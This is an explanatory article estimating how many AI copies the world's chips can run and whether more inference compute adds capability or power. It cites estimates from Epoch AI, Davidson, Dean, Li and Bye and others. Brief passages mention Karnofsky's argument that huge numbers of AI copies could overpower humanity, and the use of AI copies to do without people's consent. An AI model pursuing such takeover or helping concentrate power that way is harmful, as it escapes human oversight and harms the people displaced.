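# Whether large increases in deployed computing power change what AI can do and the power it confers

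## What does it mean to add computing power without adding intelligence?

Deployed compute, also known as inference compute, is the computing power available for running an artificial intelligence (AI) model after its developer has finished training it. It is separate from training compute, which the developer uses once to create the model. A company that doubles its stock of chips can run twice as many copies of a finished model, or let each copy work for longer, without changing the model. A large increase in deployed compute might only multiply the output, as a second identical factory does. It might also bring new problems within reach, speed up research on AI itself, or let the owner of the chips do without other people's help. The result depends on how the owner uses the extra computing power and on the kind of work the copies do.

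### Training a model and running it

A language model is a program built around a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's software repeatedly shows the model text and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy it exactly.

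Running the model means using those fixed numbers to produce text, one token at a time. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model computes each token from all the text before it, including the tokens it has already added, so it can't start the hundredth token until it has finished the ninety-ninth.

A copy, or instance, is one running session. Many copies can share one set of weights on the same chips, while each keeps the text of its own session so far. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, points out that an operator can duplicate a system's memory state along with its code. If one copy has spent a week learning its way around a company's software, a thousand others can start where it left off.

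An agent is a copy that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to this definition that an agent works with little or no human oversight and may delegate tasks to other agents. A person therefore does not always choose how many copies are at work.

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this unit in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* to estimate how much computing power the leading developers devote to research, training and inference. The world's total AI computing power had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*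 (2026). The unit is only a rough guide to how well a chip runs a finished model, because performance also depends on memory and on how fast chips pass data to one another. Epoch AI published a separate index for inference in November 2026 that includes both.

### Four ways to spend more computing power

Suppose a task takes a model 10,000 tokens and one copy produces 100 tokens a second, so it finishes in 100 seconds. An operator who now has enough computing power to generate a million tokens has four basic options.

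| Use of the extra computing power | What a million tokens buy | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| More copies | A hundred different tasks, done side by side | 100 seconds |
| Faster copies | A hundred tasks done in sequence by one copy at a hundred times the speed, each able to build on the last | 1 second per task, 100 seconds in all |
| Longer thinking | One task, on which one copy works for a million tokens | About 2¾ hours |
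| More attempts | A hundred separate answers to one task | 100 seconds |

The numbers are invented, and real hardware limits the speed of a single copy, but they show that the same budget can have very different effects depending on how it is used. Running more copies raises throughput, the total work done per unit of time, but not serial speed, so tasks whose steps must be done in order go no faster. Thinking longer lets a copy notice mistakes and abandon failed approaches. Separate attempts differ because the model usually chooses its tokens partly at random. To benefit from them, the operator needs a verifier, meaning a test, proof checker or judge that can tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

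Whether any of this adds intelligence depends on whether holding intelligence fixed means keeping the same weights or the same performance. Making more copies does both, since the thousandth copy has the same weights as the first and would get the same average score on an exam. Longer thinking keeps only the weights the same. Genewein and colleagues describe today's models as having frozen parameters (another word for weights) but gaining ability in use through "test-time scaling", which means using extra computation to reason or to search among possible answers. They say this can expand a model's capabilities beyond what training gave it, though only "to some degree".

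The other two options, faster copies and repeated attempts, fall somewhere between. A faster copy gets the same score on an untimed exam but may get a better one on a timed exam. Repeated attempts don't improve any single run, but a hundred runs combined with a good verifier can solve problems that one run usually fails.

Holding the weights fixed is a cleaner convention than holding performance fixed, because anyone with access to the weights file can check whether it has changed, whereas performance varies with the time limit, the tools and the notes a copy starts with. But a model with fixed weights has no single level of ability. Anyone who says a company runs a million "human-level" workers therefore has to specify how long each one thinks, since chips used for one copy's long deliberation could have run other copies. The convention is even harder to apply to AI research, because the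 copies' work may produce new and better weights.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The best-known terms for these differences come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which divides intelligence far beyond the human level into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

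Faster copies correspond to the speed form and more copies to the collective form. Longer thinking doesn't clearly fit the scheme, and it may look like the quality form to someone who sees only the answers.

Bostrom claims that collectives do best on work that divides into parts which members can pursue in parallel and verify independently. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligence* (2023), a short summary of the idea, gives the examples of building a space shuttle and running a hamburger franchise. Engineers can design a shuttle's engine and heat shield at the same time, and can test the engine before the heat shield is ready. Bostrom thinks a loosely organised collective of any size might never solve a problem whose parts all depend on one another, with no "independently verifiable solution steps". He suggests that some scientific breakthroughs and some strategic thinking may be problems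 of this kind. This is a conjecture, and he concedes that nobody can see clearly which problems qualify.

He also allows an exception, since the collective might first raise its own intelligence and then return to the problem. *Superintelligence 5* distinguishes direct reach, what each form can do as it stands, from indirect reach, what it could do after building one of the others. The three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach. This does not establish how long building another form would take.

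### The corporation as an example

Corporations are the most familiar example of a group that can do more than its members. AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to the risks of AI, notes that a firm can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work can be divided into pieces that one person can handle. But however many people it hired, the firm could not write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. The site also says that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably fail, though Einstein succeeded. The argument that more people cannot substitute for more intelligence rests mostly on this last example, which is a thought experiment.

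The measured evidence is old and small in scale. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects experiments comparing groups with individuals, in which the groups mostly did better. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning puzzles far more often than people working alone, but nobody, alone or in a group, solved the last two. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups did better than individuals at a game of twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. In Thorndike's 1938 experiment, the most suggestive of these, groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but had no advantage at making them. Solvers can check a word against the letters that cross it, while someone composing a grid has to fit every word to its neighbours. This matches Bostrom's distinction fairly well, although word puzzles are weak evidence for a claim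 about science.

Large firms make elementary errors too. A commenter on the AI Impacts page notes that a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive or corrects some other mistake that outsiders had recognised for years, and concludes that corporations are not superintelligent. Bostrom's definition also excludes them, since according to AISafety.info he reserves "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any present human group.

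Compared with employees, AI copies have an advantage and a disadvantage. Employees have their own purposes, and firms spend heavily on keeping them aligned. A group of identical programs with a common goal, which Bostrom calls a "copy clan", would avoid that problem. But much of a firm's strength comes from people who know different things. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any one doctor because its doctors trained in different fields. Copies of one model all start with the same knowledge, so a thousand more of them can do more work but add no new expertise, unless the operator gives them different notes or tools.

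*AGIs as collectives* offers an intuition for each side. It argues that a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans collaborating, because the parts of one brain work together more efficiently than two people can. But it also argues that the trouble for chimpanzees came from millions of humans rather than one brilliant one, because those millions accumulated a culture that made them far more capable together than any of them was alone. Experiments would have to determine how much of that advantage a group of AI agents could reproduce.

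### Superintelligence measured against organisations

Genewein and colleagues use numbers in their definition of superintelligence. They define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Limiting the experts to 2010 technology prevents them from building an ASI to solve the problem.

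A single ASI may also "consist of a collective of millions of instances", so a population of copies could together meet the threshold for ASI even if no individual copy had improved. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years supply 200,000 person-years of labour, and 200,000 copies each working at the pace of one expert would supply the same amount in one year.

Matching the labour does not meet the definition, however, because an AGI in this sense is equivalent to a median person and the rival team consists of experts. A footnote makes the definition stricter by setting the human standard at the best that a group recruited from all of humanity could achieve, whether through a team of ideal size or its best individual. The copies would therefore have to match Einstein as well as the smartphone company.

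The report accepts that running more instances "would not increase an individual model's intelligence". It also says it is hard to deny that having millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would be the step from AGI to ASI. That may be true, but the example increases speed and numbers together, so it cannot show which of them is responsible. It also assumes that the copies can work together, which the report treats as a separate route to superintelligence with its own unknowns.

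### Three senses of "qualitative change"

A million copies of an AI system translating a million documents produce a lot of translation, but nothing different in kind. More computing power makes a qualitative difference if it has at least one of three effects, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

More computing power may make a task solvable that was not solvable before. Suppose a model finds a particular proof in one run out of a thousand. An operator who runs it once will almost certainly not get the proof, but one who runs it ten thousand times and checks the results with a proof-checking program almost certainly will.

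Progress may begin to accelerate itself. If copies of a model discover how to run that model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies, all of which can look for further efficiency gains. Progress accelerates only if the number of copies grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding those gains.

More computing power may also let an actor do without the cooperation or consent of others. A ruler who needs thousands of officials to collect taxes has to keep them willing, and they can resign, leak information or refuse. If copies of an AI system assess the taxes and do the paperwork, the ruler has fewer people to persuade. This can happen even if every copy is somewhat worse at the job than the official it replaces.

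## How many copies of an AI system can the world's chips run?

Researchers estimate the number of AI copies at work in the world from the hardware, since no register lists them. They calculate how many tokens the chips can produce in a day, then divide by the number of tokens assumed to equal one worker's daily output. Engineers can check the chips' token output against measurements, but the token equivalent of a worker's day is much harder to determine, and the figures in use range from 240,000 to 8 million.

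### How a chip reads a prompt and writes an answer

An AI chip has circuits that do arithmetic and, beside them, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that holds the model's weights. The weights have to move from the memory to the circuits before the chip can use them. The chip can move data and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a job takes.

When a user sends a prompt, the chip first processes all the prompt's tokens together, in a stage called prefill. It loads each weight once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the loading. Prefill also produces the key-value (KV) cache, a store of intermediate results that lets the model add each new token without reprocessing the whole text.

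Writing the answer, or decoding, is instead limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the memory. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to load the weights again for every token. It does very little arithmetic with each load, so its circuits are idle most of the time until more data arrives.

Operators get around this by batching. The chip loads the weights once and uses them to write the next token of several hundred answers to different users. But each conversation has its own cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer, and the chip must load every cache at every step.

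### One rack, worked through

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates this for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. The estimate assumes the model runs on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 chips, which come in racks of 72. A rack can read 576 terabytes a second from memory. At four bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, so reading them all once takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

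Suppose each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, and call the number of users a rack serves at once *B*. Reading the prompts takes 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user, and writing the answers takes another half a millisecond. Writing 1,000 tokens also means loading the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds however many users there are, plus half a millisecond per user for the caches. The rack can read the next group's prompts while it writes the current group's answers, so a full round takes whichever of these is longer:

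- arithmetic: 1.5 × *B* milliseconds
- moving data: 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

With 100 users, moving data is the bottleneck. A round takes 919 milliseconds, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, moving data and doing the arithmetic each take 1.3 seconds, and the rack produces about 667,000 tokens a second, six times as many. Past that point arithmetic is the bottleneck, and adding users slows everyone down without increasing total output.

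At the stage where memory is the limit, operators can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Loading the weights once can then yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates the gain at about three times for writing but 1.6 to 2 times overall, because speculative decoding doesn't help with reading prompts.

With these refinements, the formula gives just over 600,000 tokens a second per rack. Real racks are slower because chips wait for one another and software adds delays. To account for this, the researchers fitted the formula to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model with the same core design. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, which lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second. This is still an extrapolation, because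 the largest measured systems were much smaller than a full rack.

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks. Running Kimi K2.6, these racks could generate about 20 billion tokens a second in response to 8,000-token prompts. The total falls to 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, which are typical of coding agents, and to 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Making the prompt sixteen times as long therefore cuts output by a factor of forty, partly because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, and the arithmetic for this grows with the square of the length. Agents that work for hours build up long contexts, so an estimate based on chatbot conversations would greatly overstate how many agents the same chips can run.

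These totals cover only the two kinds of rack, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. They also probably overstate how many copies of the best closed models those racks could run, because Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than those models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI infers from the prices that it is significantly larger.

### How fast the capacity is growing

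According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the arithmetic capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI finds that memory bandwidth has grown faster, at 4.1-fold a year, and now totals 70 million terabytes a second. That total covers all the AI chips it believes have shipped since 2022, some of which may be waiting for a data centre or may never run. In the long run the slower-growing resource sets the limit, and the Kimi calculation gives growth of about 3.4-fold a year if the model and prompt length stay the same. Demand for tokens is probably growing faster than that.

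A more recent measurement, using Epoch AI's index for inference, is higher. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while peak arithmetic speed at eight-bit precision grew only 2.6-fold. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the details. The comparison runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and the 4.6-fold estimate has a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Each chip's score is the number of agent requests it could handle at once if every request had 262,000 tokens already in the cache and added about 1,000 more. By this measure, one GB300 has the capacity of eight of Nvidia's older H200s. Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity to run agents but only half of its peak arithmetic speed.

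The 4.6-fold figure probably overstates the lasting trend. Replacing H200s with GB300s was an unusually large step, and Epoch AI expects the next step, to Nvidia's VR200, to bring a factor of about 2.2. When the researchers checked their index against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate would be unaffected if every chip fell short by half, but if the new chips fall further short than the old ones, perhaps because programmers have had less time to tune software for them, real capacity has grown more slowly than the index.

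All these rates are for a fixed model. A cheaper model of equal ability also raises the number of copies. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a research listing page, reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying this by the growth in chips would double-count the effect of better chips, which are one reason the cost fell.

### From tokens to workers

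In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5, then its leading model. To do this, it estimated daily token output in two ways. The first was based on computing power. OpenAI seemed to have about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ operations a day at realistic efficiency. If GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, those chips could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage. Some 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, make 16 trillion tokens, and use through customers' own software brings the total to about 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

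The researchers assumed a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The division then gives 80 million workers. But this treats a token from GPT-5 as worth a token of human thought. The alternative is to count the tokens the model uses to do a piece of work. In data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on tasks it has timed with people, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full working day.

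| What stands for one worker | Tokens per working day | Workers OpenAI could deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, at its most economical | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, at its least economical | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| The computation of a human brain | not used | About 100,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate from the first three rows is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, so the median indicates the order of magnitude at best.

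The last row uses an older method that doesn't count tokens. It assumes the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a very uncertain figure, and estimates how many brains OpenAI's chips could match. The result is about seventy times smaller than the median because the method assumes that a machine needs as much arithmetic as a brain to do a person's work. GPT-5 evidently needs much less for the tasks it can do. At human thinking speed it would write eight or nine tokens a second, which on Epoch AI's figures takes between one and five trillion operations, at most a two-hundredth of the brain estimate.

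Epoch AI was reassured that Google's models handled about 35 trillion tokens a day, a total of the same order. But Google counts tokens processed, and Epoch AI later judged that such totals very likely include the tokens models read as well as those they write. The difference is very large for agents. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Agents there used 7.3 trillion tokens, against 1.4 trillion for people, but more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which are text the model had already processed. Dividing such a total by 240,000 would therefore count text the model was rereading as work it had done.

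Applying the same conversion to the Blackwell racks requires the rough assumption that Kimi K2.6 uses as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did. With very long prompts, 500 million tokens a second is 43 trillion a day, equivalent to between 5 million and 54 million workers on METR's tasks. With short prompts, the same racks would supply the equivalent of between 200 million and 2 billion workers. Context length affects these estimates more than any plausible error in the number of chips.

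### What the memory shipped through 2027 could run

By October 2026, Epoch AI had forecast that all the AI chips shipped through 2027 could together run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the leading models. Li and Bye (2026) outline the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They started with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because they think its supply limits the production of AI chips. Epoch AI had found that the four largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, measured by value. Li and Bye projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 and calculated how many GB300 chips, or their equivalents, manufacturers could build with that memory. They then multiplied the result by the number of agents one such chip can run, drawing on serving benchmarks and the cost of an hour of an agent's work.

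A serving benchmark measures how many users or agents a machine can handle before its answers become too slow. For example, AA-AgentPerf, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding sessions. According to Nvidia, the requests range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000, and the simulated agent typically waits about a second between requests for its tools to finish. The result depends on the speed the tester requires, since a chip can handle more agents if each can run more slowly.

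An agent that runs all week works 168 hours, compared with a full-time employee's 40, so Li and Bye's range corresponds to the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, equal in hours to 8 billion full-time workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this the upper bound. It is at least eleven times the figure for the leading models, so the choice of model affects the forecast more than any other choice.

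These figures are for what the hardware could support. Data centres may take longer to build than the memory takes to ship, and companies will use a large share of the chips for training and experiments. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power earned money at current prices, AI companies would take in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. The companies' recent growth, if it continued, would bring them to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which gives some idea of how much capacity could be spare.

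### Estimates from before 2026

Earlier writers mostly asked the narrower question of how many copies of a finished model a company could run if it stopped training and used the same chips. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, worked this out for GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. At a trillion operations per token, those chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. Real chips would probably have fallen well short of this, because the calculation counts only arithmetic and memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates text.

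The result for later models depends on how the computation needed to produce each token changes as training grows. Suppose a company uses 10,000 times as much computation to train a new model, over the same number of days. If each token takes no more computation to produce, the company's chips can run 10,000 times as many copies. If the company splits the increase evenly between a larger model and more training text, each token takes 100 times as much computation, and the chips can run only 100 times as many copies. Davidson assumed an even split and expected about 30 million copies two generations after GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that computation per token would stay roughly flat, because prices had fallen as models improved, and arrived at perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

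Dean (2025) did take memory into account in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress. He imagined a leading company in 2027 that uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. In his worked example, a specialised chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. The weights of a ten-trillion-parameter model fill 5 terabytes, other uses take 1.8, and the remaining 11 hold the caches of 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens each, at 25 gigabytes per session. A thousand such chips could therefore run 440,000 copies, though slowly. Kimi K2.6, a model a tenth as large, would need less than one gigabyte for a session of that length, so a developer who finds a better way to compress the cache can fit many more copies in memory without shrinking the model.

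Dean expected the company to run fewer copies per chip than the maximum so that each copy would run faster. His detailed table lists 300,000 copies in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year, while his summary gives about a million. Those 600,000 copies would each write 430 tokens a second, for a total of 22 trillion a day, which is slightly more than Epoch AI thought OpenAI was already generating in 2025. At 240,000 tokens per working day, that output would count as about 90 million workers. Comparing Dean's 600,000 with Epoch AI's 7 million therefore makes his company's workforce look smaller, even though it would produce slightly more tokens from models he assumes are far more capable.

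His hardware forecast has been fairly accurate so far. He expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and The Decoder reported a count of just over 15 million in January 2026.

| Estimate | What it counts | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Copies of GPT-4 on the chips that trained it | 300,000 | Chips write answers as efficiently as they train |
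| Dean | Copies doing research at one company, end of 2027 | 600,000 | The company spends 6% of its computing power on them and favours speed |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Eight-hour workers on OpenAI's chips | 7 million | Tokens that stand for a working day |
| Li and Bye | Agents running at once on memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 | 33 to 171 million, or 1.9 billion | Which model they run |

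### Workers on some tasks and not on others

Seven million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. But Epoch AI warns that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million people. The estimate applies only to tasks that GPT-5 can complete, and there are many that it can't complete however much computing power it gets.

The number of tokens a model needs to do an hour of human work varies by task, even among the tasks it can do. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but on some of METR's software tasks it needs thirty times as many. The same chips can therefore do the work of many more translators than programmers. Any estimate of the total number of "workers" has to assume a mix of tasks, which would be different for a software company and a hospital.

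Li and Bye's comparison is looser still, because it matches hours rather than output. An agent that works all night without solving a problem adds as many hours to their total as one that works all night and solves it. They note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality varies. Their range is best read as the number of agents that could be running.

The counts can also be too low, because converting an AI system's work into human working days leaves out anything it may do that no person could. Epoch AI therefore expects its method to become more meaningful, "at least as a lower bound" on economic impact, as models learn to do more of what people do. Even if no chips are added, a new model can raise the count by completing tasks that its predecessor always failed, or lower it by using more tokens per task, perhaps ten times as many.

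## Does finishing a new model suddenly release a large workforce?

Training a model occupies thousands of chips. When training ends, the developer can use those chips to run the model. Each copy needs only a small fraction of them, so the developer could start a very large number of copies within days. Some writers on AI therefore expect powerful systems to arrive in hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. The number of extra copies a company would actually get depends on how much computing power training takes compared with running a copy, and on how the company was using its other chips beforehand.

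### Two meanings of "compute overhang"

Writers call this situation a compute overhang or hardware overhang, but they use the term in different senses. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the older sense, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Suppose chips get cheaper every year but nobody can write a program that does a scientist's job. Each year of delay adds to the number of artificial scientists the world could run on the day somebody succeeds. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, AI Impacts expects the first powerful systems to be costly and to remain rare.

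Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that a runaway rise in machine intelligence would probably be slower and more predictable if it came early than late, because the later the software arrives, the more cheap hardware is available to run it. Sandberg summarised the argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes a related case in which a new algorithm creates the surplus. Each copy of the AI then needs far less computation, so chips that were fully occupied can suddenly run many more copies.

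The newer sense, freed hardware, doesn't require any chips to be idle beforehand. It arises because training a model takes many more chips than running one copy. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. *Taboo compute overhang* proposes another definition, in which developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs, but recommends avoiding the term or defining it with each use. That definition is about better models, while waiting hardware and freed hardware are both about running more copies.

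### How many tokens a training budget buys

To write one token, a model does one multiplication and one addition for each weight it uses. If it uses *N* weights, that makes 2*N* operations. Training on a token begins with the same calculation, called the forward pass. A backward pass then works out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training costs roughly 6*N* operations per token. For a model trained on *D* tokens:

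- training takes 6 × *N* × *D* operations
- writing one token takes 2 × *N* operations
- the training budget would therefore pay for 6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* tokens

The number of weights cancels out, so the answer is the same for large and small models. It is also the same for models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as Kimi K2.6, which uses 32 billion of its trillion weights, according to Epoch AI.

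The computing power used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens can generate 45 trillion new ones. At 240,000 tokens per working day, a figure based on human thinking speed, that is about 190 million worker-days, or about 750,000 people working 250 days a year. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's work. At that rate, the same computing power would yield only 6 to 56 million worker-days.

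The 190 million worker-days are a total amount of labour, which the developer can use quickly or slowly. If training took 100 days, the same chips could do all of this work in the next 100 days, with 1.9 million AI workers.

Real chips would supply a smaller workforce than the formula gives, because long prompts add arithmetic that it leaves out and chips do less arithmetic per second when generating text than when training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that ordinary training reaches 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model generates a lot of text, they assume 5 to 20%, and in an appendix only 1 to 10%. If chips are half as efficient at generating text as at training, the workforce is half the size it would be at equal efficiency.

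### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave a far larger figure in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. Arguing that AI systems could overpower humanity, he estimated that whoever built the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the number of people Intel or Google employed, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population.

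He took his assumptions from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

At human thinking speed, or 8.3 tokens a second, 45 trillion tokens would keep one copy running day and night for about 170,000 years. Karnofsky's figure is more than 1,800 times as large, even though each of his copies needs a lot of computing power to run. At that speed, 10¹⁴ operations a second allows 12 trillion operations per token, enough for a model that uses 6 trillion weights at once. Epoch AI estimated 100 to 600 billion operations per token for GPT-5.

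The whole gap comes from the amount of training. Spending 10³⁰ operations on a model with 6 trillion weights means training it on 28 quadrillion tokens, which is also more than 1,800 times 15 trillion. Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies therefore depends on the guess that a human-level system needs vastly more training for its size than a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If developers can reach human level with much less training, they will get there sooner but with fewer copies. Karnofsky assumes an early arrival, around 2036, and notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give an even higher count.

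Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a lower figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of instances of it, based on the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world might limit it.

### Why copies grow more slowly than training compute

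When a developer splits extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more text, as Davidson assumed, the number of copies grows more slowly than the compute. Under the token formula, the training compute is enough to run the model for 3*D* tokens, and *D* grows only with the square root of that compute. In an example from the commenter on the AI Impacts blog, a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train, but *D* only triples. If the developer puts the whole increase into a larger model, the number of tokens doesn't increase.

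Reinforcement learning complicates this. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Each token costs 2*N* operations to write and about 6*N* to learn from, a total of 8*N*, which would pay for four new tokens. A developer that trains on *D* tokens of text and *R* tokens of the model's own attempts therefore has a budget worth 3*D* + 4*R* tokens. If both are 15 trillion, the budget is worth 105 trillion tokens, more than double the earlier figure. (An attempt that the developer discards without learning from it costs only 2*N* per token.)

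This increases the total labour but shrinks the jump at the end of training. During reinforcement learning, the chips are already running many copies of a nearly finished model. Ending the updates frees at most three quarters of the arithmetic, so the number of copies can rise at most fourfold. If writing reaches 10% of the chips' peak speed and updating reaches 30%, each takes half the time, and ending the updates only doubles the number of copies. Most of the workforce already exists by then, and the developer only has to switch it from exercises to real work.

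### Increasing returns from training once

A company that gets more chips can both train a better model and run more copies of it. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the computing power yields more than twice the output. A firm has to train each human employee separately, but an AI developer trains a model once and can spread the cost over any number of copies.

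The argument assumes that doubling a given model's inference compute doubles its output, and that developers can trade training compute for inference compute and vice versa. For example, they can train a smaller model on more text so that it needs less compute to run, or train a model less and let it make many attempts at each problem. Suppose that *x* times the training compute gives the same output with *x*ᶜ times less inference compute. Output is then proportional to *I* × *T*ᶜ, where *I* is inference compute and *T* is training compute. Epoch AI puts *c* at around 1, with substantial uncertainty, and illustrates the result with four models.

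| Model | Training (FLOP) | Inference (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| B | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 |

Model D uses twice as much compute as model A and produces four times the output. Model B is model A with twice as many copies, and it produces twice the output. The extra return comes entirely from the better training of C and D, so the argument gives no reason to think that more copies of a finished model do more than multiply its output. A company would also have to wait for another training run to get that extra return.

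Epoch AI accepts that the exchange works only over a limited range, typically a few factors of ten. Increasing returns don't require a wider range if training and inference grow together, because their ratio can stay within this one. But the returns must end eventually, because otherwise a large enough stock of chips could generate a token with less than one operation, which is impossible. Until then, their effect could be large. In Epoch AI's simplest model, AI systems make more chips, and with *c* = 1 each doubling of the chips doubles their growth rate. That model assumes that output rises in exact proportion to the number of copies and that chips never wear out.

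### Why companies spend similar amounts on training and running

The same tradeoff gives companies a reason not to use far more compute for training than for inference, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from a rule of thumb by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that each known technique cuts compute about tenfold on one side while raising it somewhat more than tenfold on the other.

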